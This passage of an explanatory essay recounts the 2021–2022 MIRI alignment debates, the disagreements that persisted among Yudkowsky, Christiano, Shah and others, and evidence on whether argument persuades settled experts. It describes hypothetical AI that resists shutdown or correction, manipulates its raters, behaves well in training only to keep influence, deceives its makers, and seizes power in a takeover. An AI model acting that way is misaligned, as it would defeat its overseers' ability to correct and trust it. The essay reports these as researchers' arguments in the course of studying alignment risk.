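# Why alignment researchers stayed apart after long debate, and what that implies for persuading AI lab leaders

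## The 2021–2022 dialogues and what was in dispute

AI alignment is the work of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Alignment researchers worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because people might be unable to stop it if it had the wrong aims. The worst outcome would be an existential catastrophe. A reply in *AI views and disagreements AMA* gives the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, "anything that destroys humanity's longterm potential". This covers human extinction and also a future in which people survive but have no say over what happens to them.

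Alignment researchers broadly agree that this danger deserves attention, but they disagree a great deal about how large it is. In the autumn of 2021, several of them tried to argue it out in writing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, opened channels on the chat service Discord and invited researchers from other organisations to debate there. MIRI's senior staff were among the most pessimistic people in the field.

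Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took part in most of the conversations. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, moderated the early ones and argued for much the same views as Yudkowsky. Their main opponents were Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small research non-profit; Richard Ngo, who had recently joined OpenAI; and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who also wrote a newsletter on alignment research. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, joined the exchanges about forecasting, on which she had written a long report. Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute joined some of the talks. *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists all of these affiliations except Soares's.

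The conversations ran from 5 September to 27 November 2021, according to MIRI's index. Yudkowsky opened the first by saying that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that some people seemed to disagree, and that he hoped they could resolve the issue that day. He and Ngo typed until 11:30 p.m. Ngo's time, breaking for lunch after about 90 minutes. Other participants could read along and comment. Between sessions, Ngo summarized both sides' arguments in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording. Yudkowsky had to object so often to having something called his main argument that he put a request not to do so at the head of the published log. He explained that he had picked his points to address the places where Ngo in particular got stuck, so the logs should not be read as a full statement of his case.

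Rob Bensinger of MIRI lightly edited the transcripts and posted them, as he notes in *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editors fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages for clarity, and withheld the names of people who preferred not to appear. The last logs came out on 28 February 2022, the day before MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Two days later the participants took questions on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this field's discussion happens. A reader in that session, the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations AMA Discussion*, put the whole series at 198,846 words by the site's count, which is a little over thirteen hours of reading at 250 words a minute.

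Most of those words go to three disputes.

### Whether a very capable AI is a dangerous one

Yudkowsky expected that only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it was built. After that, too many people would have a system that could kill everyone if somebody made it powerful enough. So he thought one of the early groups would have to use its own AI to stop all the others. He called this a "pivotal act". His stock example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU (the chips that AI runs on) in the world. He used the example to show how much power the job would take, and was not proposing to do it. His dispute with Ngo was over whether an AI with that much power could also be safe.

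Ngo thought an AI might be able to help with alignment research without being dangerous if it understood the world far better than people do but was far worse at pursuing goals in it. He wanted to use such systems for that research before anyone built dangerous ones. Humans evolved by surviving and competing with one another, so it is unsurprising that they seek power. A neural network that learns to prove theorems or answer scientific questions gets much less practice at surviving and competing. Ngo took some encouragement from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while barely behaving like an agent.

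Yudkowsky replied that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the ability to drive blue cars, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. In his view, the same holds for solving very hard problems and steering the world towards a chosen result. Both involve searching through possible actions for those that lead to a desired outcome, which is what he meant by "consequentialism". He did not find GPT-3 a convincing counterexample because he saw it as a mass of memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not by itself produce AGI. Ngo then raised the example of a planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and never acts on them. Yudkowsky granted that this would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it, but said that giving the planner the real situation as its next hypothetical would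 produce the dangerous system without any other change to its internals.

Soares was not sure that this had got across, and on 12 September he wrote out his own version. He argued that a plan for getting rich that works almost every time, whatever rivals and accidents turn up, must include ways to notice when things have gone off course and correct them. He compared it to a laser that must hit a small, distant target through fog and past mirrors, and so needs some way to refocus when fog scatters the beam and to change direction when a mirror deflects it. In this analogy, if the builders decide to switch the AI off, that is another patch of fog, and if they decide to change its goal, that is another mirror. The builders are therefore asking for a beam that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause.

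Soares and Yudkowsky claimed that ordinary training would not produce such an exception, that nobody knew how to produce one on purpose, and that there would be little time to learn how. Neither called an exception impossible, and Yudkowsky kept replacing "will" in Ngo's summaries with "by default" or "on our current trajectory".

Ngo accepted much of this for AI of unlimited ability. His doubts were about the first systems to surpass human level, which he expected to be messier than the theory, much as people are. He asked whether training could tilt such a system so that 99% of its effort went into the task and 1% into manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines is already lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. When they resumed on 14 September, Ngo said that Yudkowsky was relying too heavily on one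 powerful abstraction, as he had once relied on the idea of self-improving AI, while real progress had come from running large networks on many chips. Yudkowsky admitted that he had missed that route but did not agree that this weakened his current argument.

Soares tried repeatedly to state the crux, the question whose answer would change a participant's view of the larger dispute. In his best version, the question was how far one can get with shallow, pattern-matching AI. If such systems can do enough to end the danger, then researchers can study them, learn to align them, and may never need the laser. Soares expected them to fall well short, and spent almost none of his effort on aligning them.

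### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than that. People call it slow or fast depending on how gradual it is, but they can easily misunderstand each other's use of these terms. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano tried to reduce this confusion with a test based on world economic output. As quoted in the log of his discussion with Yudkowsky, the test counts takeoff as slow if there is a complete four-year period in which output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period must be complete because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

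If output grows by a fraction g each year and doubles in four years, then (1 + g)⁴ = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 0.189, or about 19% a year. Doubling in one year means growth of 100%. For ordinary times, Christiano used a figure of 3% a year, at which output doubles in about 23 years. His slow takeoff is therefore slow only compared with a fast one, since the world economy would grow at about six times its normal pace for four years and then double in a single year. In a fast takeoff, growth would jump to the one-year doubling without those four intermediate years.

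Christiano expects the middle stage because, before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would already change the world nearly as much. On 14 September Yudkowsky typed his reactions to the essay as he read it. He agreed that there would be precursors of some sort but denied that this implied much. His main forecast was that the economy would grow at about 5% a year until, quite suddenly, everyone died.

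He argued first that a technology can contain nearly all of the final design and have almost none of its effect. Chimpanzees, he said, have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nothing like 10% of the human impact on the planet. He asked which forerunner of Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His second argument was that bureaucracy would delay AI's effect on the economy. People could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so an AI that cut the day to an hour would add almost nothing to output. Only an AI strong enough to get around the bureaucracy would noticeably raise output, and by then it would be too late.

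In his essay, Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for being useful, whereas engineers do try to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should increase more evenly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human without adding very many genes. He said this shows that a small design change can bring a huge gain in generality, and that AI developers might also find such a change before their more limited products had time to spread through the economy.

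The dispute over growth rates rests on a disagreement about what AI researchers already had in 2021. In MIRI's summary, Christiano held that GPT-3 was essentially AGI technology already and needed decades of steadily increasing computing power, while Yudkowsky held that nobody yet knew how to build AGI and that its arrival would probably take people by surprise. This matters for safety because, if Christiano is right, there will be years of valuable, faulty, highly visible systems to learn from, and by the end, he wrote, probably everyone is "already freaking out". Yudkowsky cited Covid-19 as an example of how governments behave when they are freaking out. Of the disputes in the logs, this one comes closest to being testable, and the two men later looked for bets on it.

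### Whether alignment carries over as skill does

Shah already agreed with Yudkowsky on a good deal before their conversation of 6 to 14 November. In a summary of the earlier debate, which he circulated beforehand and which appears in the conversation log, he agreed that plans with very large effects need consequentialist reasoning, that such reasoning is a major thing to fear, and that people will end up building AI that does it. But he thought it was frightening only when it had a bad goal, and that there was a fair chance its goal would be good enough even without much special effort.

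Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case, and Shah made one up. An AI reads tweets and emails that a user might receive and drafts replies, which the user marks as good or bad. At this stage the system is too weak to do harm or to fool the user. Yudkowsky called such settings "weak-safe". Later the same system, or a stronger one with the same training, gets a job in which a bad answer could kill people, such as designing nanomachines. The question is whether it would still behave well.

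Yudkowsky expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail". Corrigibility, a term he introduced to the field, means whatever would keep an imperfectly built AI from resisting its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. He therefore expected the system to keep its skill in the new job but lose its willingness to accept correction. He cited humans as a precedent. Natural selection shaped them by a single strict standard, the spread of their genes, yet they have no built-in desire to meet that standard, even though their intelligence works well enough to take them from the savannah into space.

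Soares supplied the mechanism. General problem-solving habits help with every task an AI faces, so training constantly reinforces them, and they have a simple mathematical core. Human values lack such a core, and training reinforces them far less because most tasks don't involve them. MIRI's researchers had also tried to specify a goal that would let people switch an AI off without giving the AI a reason to prevent or cause the shutdown, but every attempt had failed. Soares said they had hoped to show that the conflict was only superficial.

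Shah was not convinced. He said that a lot of human values are implicit in the Internet text that language models learn to predict, and that training on people's ratings is not so far removed from those values either. He also used the car analogy to argue the opposite point. Yudkowsky would never accept that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones, so Shah asked why he was sure that good behaviour would stop outside its training. Shah saw no particular reason for the system in the example to be safe, and no great reason for it to be unsafe. He repeated the next day that he was calling these systems "not overwhelmingly likely to be unsafe", which is a much weaker claim than calling them safe.

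Yudkowsky was close to certain, while Shah considered many outcomes possible, so the two were not defending opposite forecasts. In the first session, Ngo had described his own view as similarly spread out. Yudkowsky therefore had to rule out nearly every way of avoiding disaster, while his opponents only had to show that some remained possible. It is not obvious what either side could have written in a chat window to settle the argument.

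### The question about persuasion

These were good conditions for changing minds. The participants knew the subject and feared the same outcome. They had nearly three months, a moderator who kept looking for the crux, and the patience to restate each other's views and accept corrections. Ngo and Shah had some stake in the question because they worked for companies that build advanced AI, but neither ran one. Even so, the main differences remained at the end. What does this show about persuasion, and does it follow that the heads of AI companies, who have far more to lose by agreeing, would be even harder to persuade?

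## How far apart the participants stayed

It helps to separate four things that the debate might have changed: the probabilities the participants stated, how well they could state the other side's view, whether they agreed on the cruxes, and whether they agreed on what to do. Two people can understand each other much better after a long debate without either changing their estimate of the odds of catastrophe. They can also agree on the odds and want opposite things done.

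The evidence on all four is patchy. Nobody asked the participants for their probabilities both before and after the talks, so most of the evidence comes from remarks they made during the talks and essays they wrote later. MIRI had also invited people because they disagreed with its staff. Researchers whom Yudkowsky had already persuaded had no reason to debate him, so the talks are a poor guide to how often alignment researchers persuade each other.

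Yudkowsky and Christiano ended one of their published discussions roughly where they had started, but some readers moved noticeably toward Yudkowsky. In the comments, a reader asked others to place themselves, before and after reading, on a scale from 1 (Christiano) to 9 (Yudkowsky). The mean of the 35 answers rose from 5.2 to 6.06. The respondents were few and self-selected, and another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had done most of the arguing, while Christiano was mainly describing his beliefs in order to find a bet.

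### Stated probabilities

In a comment of 12 November 2021, printed at the end of the Shah and Yudkowsky log, Ngo wrote that the debate had moved him about 15% of the way towards Yudkowsky's position. He did not say what he was measuring. As an illustration, if Ngo had started at a 20% chance of catastrophe and Yudkowsky had stayed at 95%, Ngo would have ended at 20 + 0.15 × 75, or about 31%, and the gap would have shrunk from 75 points to 64.

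Ngo credited most of the shift to Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate. By Shah's account, the debate did not spend much time on coordinating to avoid risky AI. It spent far more on Yudkowsky's core ideas about intelligence, which Ngo found not too implausible but too weak to support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them.

Christiano put the risk at about 10% in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, about two years before the dialogues. He agreed that he meant a change in expected value, so a 20% chance of losing half the future's value counts the same as a 10% chance of losing all of it. He thought that solving the problem really well might cut the 10% to 5%, and he acknowledged that many people who care about AI risk would start with a higher figure.

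In April 2023, he published a longer set of guesses, *My views on "doom"*. He defined an AI takeover as a world governed by AI systems, where people had failed to build AI that shared their values or cared much about helping them. Such a takeover need not kill anyone. He defined powerful AI as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
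| … by systems that humans build | 15% |
| … by smarter systems that those systems build later | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| … because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| … for other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The 46% combines takeover (22%), deaths without a takeover (9%) and other permanent mistakes made during a period of very fast change (15%). The earlier 10% measured something different, so the gap between the two numbers doesn't show that Christiano moved a long way towards Yudkowsky. The 15% and the 22% are closer to what he meant in the interview, and he warned that he gives different numbers on different days. He may have grown somewhat more worried, but he was still far from certain of catastrophe.

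Shah started from a similar position. In the same series of interviews, he put the chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention at about 90%. He offered no new figure in his talks with Yudkowsky, and he was most puzzled by how confident Yudkowsky and Soares were. At each step of their argument, he agreed that a guarantee of safety would require solving the problem they raised, but not that people would almost certainly die if it stayed unsolved.

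In his logged discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky posted one news item as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". He later posted a result on learning Atari games that he thought might flatly falsify Christiano's view. Neither item changed his overall forecast.

### Stating the other side's view

The participants made more progress here, and the debaters' corrections to Shah's summary of the Ngo debate show how. Shah circulated a draft in November 2021 and asked both debaters to check it. He released the corrected version in January 2022 as the Alignment Newsletter's *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022).

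In the draft, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky predicted catastrophe unless people found a way to constrain the goals an AI plans towards. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out many possible solutions, and Shah changed it to catastrophe "by default". Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found it plausible, though unlikely, that a narrow AI could do alignment research safely. Yudkowsky replied that it was not plausible, because the danger comes from how powerful the work is, even if the system doing it is narrow. In the published version, Shah wrote that Yudkowsky thinks any AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly already dangerous.

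Ngo also corrected Shah's description of him as thinking that narrow AI could save the world but could not destroy it, since humans would choose which plans to carry out. Ngo said that plenty of humans would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world, and the published version left out the claim Shah had attributed to him. He also disliked the word "narrow", because he had in mind any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including quite general ones.

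Shah's own opinion, printed below the summary, hardly changed between the two versions. He had corrected several mistakes about what Yudkowsky believed, but still disagreed with him about as much as before.

Soares later asked Shah to attempt an ideological Turing test, the economist Bryan Caplan's name for stating an opponent's view so well that its holders accept it as their own. Shah had to say what Soares thought would remain difficult once researchers decided to have an AI work out what people really want. Soares called the answer "Passable" but said it left out one point, that such an AI would tend to kill everyone if its builders got the first real try wrong.

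Getting that far had taken a lot of clarification. For much of their first session, Shah used "corrigibility" to mean that the AI would learn what people want by the right process, while Yudkowsky used it to mean that the AI would accept correction. One apparent disagreement was a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to give the AI the right target, but Shah had taken him to believe that learning human wishes was mathematically incompatible with being a coherent agent.

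Ngo had a similar surprise after he and Yudkowsky had debated for several long sessions. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, which he shared on 25 September, begins with the observation that AI had met several of its grand challenges, such as chess, with far less general systems than people had expected to need. Ngo expected this to continue until after AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research, and he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed not to. Yudkowsky replied in a comment that he was quite comfortable with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ended.

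These tests all went one way. Shah and Ngo tried to state Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky and Soares judged the attempts. Shah noticed this and told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky probably wasn't very clear about what Shah believed, which was understandable, since Shah had asked nearly all the questions. In 2022 Christiano wrote more bluntly that he did not think Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for people who disagree with him. Nobody gave Yudkowsky such a test in these talks, so this remains Christiano's opinion.

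### Cruxes

Shah went into his conversation with Yudkowsky believing he knew one major crux, which was whether an AI too weak to be frightening could still do useful alignment research. Yudkowsky asked what that would look like in practice and came up with three versions. An AI might hand over the textbook on building a safe superintelligence, but then it would be powerful enough to kill everyone. It might help with literature reviews, which is safe and achieves little. Or researchers might use clever training methods to translate a network's internal numbers into human language. That had always been the plan, Yudkowsky said, and he expected it to fall short. Shah said that he meant the last of these, and added that this was evidently not the crux after all. (His newsletter still called it one in January.)

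Yudkowsky often said that people must align a superintelligence correctly on the first try, because a failure would kill them. Shah agreed that nobody gets a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. He mostly rejected the stronger claim that people can't learn much about aligning a superintelligence from weaker, controllable systems. Shah suggested that if Yudkowsky held this stronger view, it would explain much of Yudkowsky's confidence.

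Yudkowsky did not quite accept this. He replied that early failures do teach something, and gave the example of the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, which failed to produce strong AI in a summer. The researchers learned from the failure that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI the following year. That leaves a real disagreement about how much people can learn from weaker systems, but it is a matter of degree and so a poor candidate for a crux.

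By 14 November, Shah had narrowed the disagreement much further. He said he would be very pessimistic too if he believed that superintelligence was coming soon, that it would pursue a bad goal by default, and that nobody had a realistic way of preventing this. He did not believe the second and third claims. He asked why the AI's abilities would serve a bad goal, and listed four arguments he could think of, which he said he understood but did not necessarily agree with.

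The conversation then stopped for three months. Yudkowsky was unhappy about leaving a major question open, and replied on 21 February 2022. One of his reasons was the precedent of human evolution, which he had already given in November. The other was that people make systematic mistakes when they rate an AI's behaviour, so an AI that learned exactly what earns a high rating would also learn that manipulating the raters earns high ratings. Both closely resemble arguments on Shah's list from November. By then Shah could largely predict Yudkowsky's answer, but they still disagreed about how much it proved.

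No other pair came as close to an agreed crux. Ngo concluded that his talks with Yudkowsky kept coming back to their different attitudes towards abstract theories, and advised people to try rederiving Yudkowsky's conclusions rather than keep debating him. Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of their time looking for something to bet on.

### The essays of June 2022

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a list of more than forty numbered points on why he expected AGI to kill everyone. Christiano answered on 19 June with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which contains 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He had chosen the items himself and wrote that the list was not exhaustive, so the counts mean little. The content of the agreements is surprising, though, coming from the leading optimist in the dialogues. (Christiano had previously run the language-model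 alignment team at OpenAI, as Filan (2021) mentions in introducing an interview with him.)

Christiano agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. He thought such systems could plausibly exist soon and that the takeover might look like an abrupt coup. He also thought the time between AI having a large impact and the world becoming unrecognisable was more likely to be years than decades, and might be months. He expected that there would probably be no strong consensus about the danger until the systems already posed a meaningful risk each year, and that even with a consensus, there was a good chance governments would respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had been 50–50 on whether humanity rises to such challenges, and Covid-19 had lowered his confidence.

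Christiano also agreed with much of the technical case. He thought companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they will not run into the problem until it is too late. He agreed that training an AI to earn a reward does not generally produce an AI that wants the reward, and that beyond a certain level of ability an AI with almost any motive would behave well in training to keep its influence. He also thought an AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. This last point is near the centre of Yudkowsky's dispute with Shah, and Christiano was closer to Yudkowsky on it. Shah said he would want to know more about how the AI was trained before saying which it would learn.

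Many of the disagreements are about what happens before anyone builds an AI that can easily overpower humanity. Christiano thought that by then weaker systems would have transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He expected AI to speed up alignment research along with everything else, and thought that people could learn a lot from experiments, including ones on AIs that deceive their makers. He preferred animal breeding to natural selection as an analogy for training, because breeders choose what they select for. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both.

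Christiano's other common complaint, made in five of the 27 disagreements, is that Yudkowsky or his claims are "overconfident". He sometimes grants that the claim might be true. He agrees that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. But he says he might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had claimed moderate rather than high confidence.

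In the comments, Ngo strongly endorsed many of Christiano's points. He thought Yudkowsky's intuitions about the broad direction of progress were excellent but too abstract to settle which solutions would work. Shah wrote that he would have agreed with almost all of Christiano's claims if he had seen them without knowing their source. He objected to one, that AI would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before it had a superhuman understanding of much of the world. Christiano agreed that the claim was incorrect and retracted it. One comment changed his mind, but the claim was narrow, and he and Shah already agreed on nearly everything around it.

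Another commenter had privately listed his disagreements with Yudkowsky before reading Christiano's list, and found that the two lists shared eleven points. Yudkowsky asked why the commenter had kept his list private, and whether others were afraid to disagree in public until Christiano did. If they were, the published dialogues understate how many researchers sided with Christiano.

### What to do

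Christiano thought Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act, in which one group uses its AI to stop all the others, was misguided. He thought well-aligned AI systems could lower the risk gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a badly aligned AI would otherwise use to grow. He also thought that a company strong enough to shut down its rivals would be strong enough to dictate terms to the world, and that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence.

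Winning strict limits on powerful computers through ordinary policy work would be historically unusual, but he thought it much more likely than human survival was by Yudkowsky's overall estimate. So on Yudkowsky's own numbers, lobbying governments looked better than a plan that involved building dangerous AI first. Shah also expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest actions.

Yudkowsky later changed his position on this point. In September 2025, he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international ban on building superintelligence. They were now asking governments to act, which Christiano had said was more promising, although a ban goes much further than anything in Christiano's essay. By then governments were discussing AI, and appealing to them no longer looked so hopeless, so it would be a mistake to credit the dialogues with the change.

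### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky had already had a similar debate with the economist Robin Hanson. From June to December 2008, they argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether a single AI project could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected many projects to trade with and copy one another, so that none would pull far ahead.

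They debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Both men lost votes because 20 fewer people voted the second time. Hanson put his victory in quotation marks and said that contrarians usually win such debates. Yudkowsky's position had not persuaded him, and in 2014 he wrote a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom", using their word for the sudden takeoff.

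Yudkowsky revised an important part of his 2008 view, but he counted the revision as a win over Hanson and concluded that events had proved him more right than he had expected. Systems had begun to generalise with very little clever design, and they improved quickly with more computing power. He thought this put reality even further from Hanson's position than he had been himself. But it also meant that AI could reach an interesting level without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary, and he now found it more plausible that the world might stay short of superintelligence for a while.

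### Where they stand now

Other alignment researchers responded to the 2025 book with much the same mixture of agreement and disagreement as in Christiano's essay three years earlier. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommended it to the general public and thought its first two parts were the best available explanation of the basic danger for such readers. But he was not persuaded of its thesis. He wrote that it failed to address counterarguments he considered crucial, and he thought little of its recommendations.

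Yudkowsky has not softened his position. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports that he defended the claim in the book's title against Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, three veteran writers on the future of technology. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) dates the event to 26 January 2026.

Shah has kept his view of how much people can learn in advance. He was first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which sets out a plan for preventing severe harm from AI. The plan assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so that researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and find flaws as they appear. Yudkowsky had told him in 2021 that researchers would learn from such tests that the problem was hard, but not how to solve it.

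## The view that argument rarely moves settled experts

Soares moderated the first of these debates in 2021, but he says he had stopped expecting such debates to end in agreement by about 2017. He explained the change in a short 2023 essay. People kept asking him why he didn't spend more time resolving disagreements with other alignment researchers, and he answered that he had tried, but the progress had not been worth the time.

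His claim is about settled experts, meaning people who have thought about a question for years, hold a firm view and know the main counterarguments. He thinks argument has plenty of uses but rarely converts a chosen expert of this kind.

### Soares's case

Soares was more hopeful about resolving disagreements when he joined the field, almost ten years before he wrote the essay. In 2014 he half believed that people who disagreed could shut themselves in a room until they came out agreeing. He tried hardest to reach agreement with five people whose views were far from MIRI's, four of whom worked at Open Philanthropy. He warned that his estimates of the time he spent were very rough, because the hours were spread in chunks over years. The estimates also include time spent reading and writing blog posts.

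| Person | Soares's estimate of hours | His range, where he gave one |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Daniel Dewey | 40 | possibly over 100 |
| Nick Beckstead | 30 | |
| Holden Karnofsky | 20 | |
| Tom Davidson | 15 | |

The estimates add up to 205 hours, or about five working weeks, nearly half of them with Christiano. Soares also spent at least a few hours with Shah.

Soares's argument depends mainly on the example of Christiano, whom he considers one of the field's most impressive researchers. Christiano had spent a lot of time working with MIRI's staff and trying to understand their views. If the two of them still could not get much closer, Soares reasoned, an extra hour with another leader in the field would probably achieve very little, since that person would know far less about what MIRI thinks and why. People do regularly tell Soares that he has convinced them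 of some central claim about AI, but they rarely started out as far from his views as Christiano, and he could not recall ever having convinced anyone on purpose. Usually someone he had not had in mind later told him that a blog post was compelling.

He had tried ordinary arguing, facilitated discussions, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably sped up progress. He had also watched other people try to resolve the same disagreements and had seen no promising results. He accepted that he had used many of his hours badly and that someone more skilful might do better, and he invited anyone who knew of an obvious method he had missed to try it.

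Soares believes that he is right and Christiano is wrong, so he assumes that Christiano is making a mistake that is hard to spot. Christiano presumably assumes the same about Soares, and Soares wrote that Christiano should strongly consider that Soares may be too entrenched to be worth another hour of his time. Soares's advice to stop trying therefore holds whichever of them is right about AI.

He attributed the difficulty partly to which questions remain. Smart people who have been in a field for a long time already agree about most things they can easily test, so their remaining disagreements are about things that are hard or impossible to test, and their world-views differ at every level of detail. If so, slow progress on these questions doesn't show that they are unusually stubborn, since they may have changed their minds readily wherever an easy test was available.

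One reader of the essay preferred a more general explanation, that science progresses one funeral at a time. Another replied that this saying is mostly untrue. The first then admitted to having no large body of rigorous evidence for it, and the second withdrew the objection. Neither had much invested in the question, which probably made it easier for them to concede.

Soares's argument is weakest where it generalizes from Christiano to other leaders of the field. He assumed that people who know less about MIRI's reasoning would be harder to persuade. But Christiano had already considered and rejected most of the arguments, so another hour with him would largely repeat them, while someone who has never properly followed an argument might still find it persuasive. A reader asked Soares how his talks had gone with promising people who had only one to three years in the field, but he gave no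 figure in hours for anyone like that.

### People without settled views

Soares said, with some admitted exaggeration, that you can convince plenty of people of things but can't convince particular people of particular things. An argument written for one opponent probably won't persuade that opponent, but it might persuade another reader. He therefore still recommended writing up one's beliefs. He also thought it worth arguing occasionally with people who see things very differently, because this exposes the weak points in one's own case.

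This could be true in two ways. Settled people may be harder to move than others, or an author with many readers may just have many chances to persuade someone. For example, if 10,000 people read an essay and each has a 1% chance of being convinced, the author can expect about 100 converts, but would still have a 99% chance of failing with any one reader chosen beforehand. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to choose the people first and then try to persuade them.

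Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Their median age was about 30, and PhD students were the largest group. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so most probably had no settled views on alignment.

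Gates asked each researcher whether and when very general AI would arrive, then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. The researchers were split fairly evenly on whether each argument was valid.

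Gates asked 58 of the interviewees whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If the other 39 had all said no, the share would be 25%. Some people also shifted as they talked. Thirty said at some point that very general AI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. The analysts checked four of those nine cases, and in all four the estimate came later in the conversation.

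Five to six months afterwards, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. Those who had reported changing their minds during the interview were much more likely to report a lasting effect.

The survey had no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting on themselves to the person who had interviewed them. A lasting effect could also be very small, and it need not have made anyone more worried about AI. Even so, Gates spent between 65 and 97 hours on the interviews, about as long as Soares spent on Christiano, and got about forty reports of a lasting effect.

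So Soares's saying is too strong for people without settled views, since Gates chose these people in advance and many of them reported some change. Being new to the subject may not be why they changed, though. The analysis found only slight evidence that the interviews had a more lasting effect on newcomers, and people's initial sympathy for the arguments didn't predict whether the effect would last.

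There is less evidence about people who only read or watch a debate. Some readers of the discussion between Yudkowsky and Christiano reported moving towards Yudkowsky's view, although Christiano did not. A commenter on Soares's essay had met several people who found the dialogues useful when entering the field, because they learned what the dangers might be and why researchers disagreed about them. One of Soares's colleagues replied that holding and publishing the dialogues was among the most obviously useful things MIRI had done.

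### Holden Karnofsky's change of mind

Soares spent about 20 hours trying to converge with Karnofsky, who had already moved a long way towards MIRI's concerns for other reasons. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, published a long critique of MIRI in 2012. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had gone from a sceptic about funding work on AI risk to an advocate of it.

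Holden Karnofsky first came across the idea of risk from advanced AI in 2007. He already accepted that AI might transform society and that there was no particular reason to assume a powerful system would share human values. He was mainly put off by how few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains that he took this to mean the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

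Karnofsky also guessed that the main counterargument was that advanced AI might be a tool, which works out answers and leaves people to decide what to do with them. MIRI seemed to assume it would be an agent, which acts in the world to achieve goals. He discussed this with several of MIRI's supporters and felt that none of them had a good explanation of why AI was likely to be an agent. Friends in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. These conversations made him more confident in his objection, and he included it in the 2012 critique.

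Karnofsky changed his mind over the next three years, mostly by learning more about the experts. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were largely uninterested in the risks MIRI discussed, or were afraid of appearing unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing those risks. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

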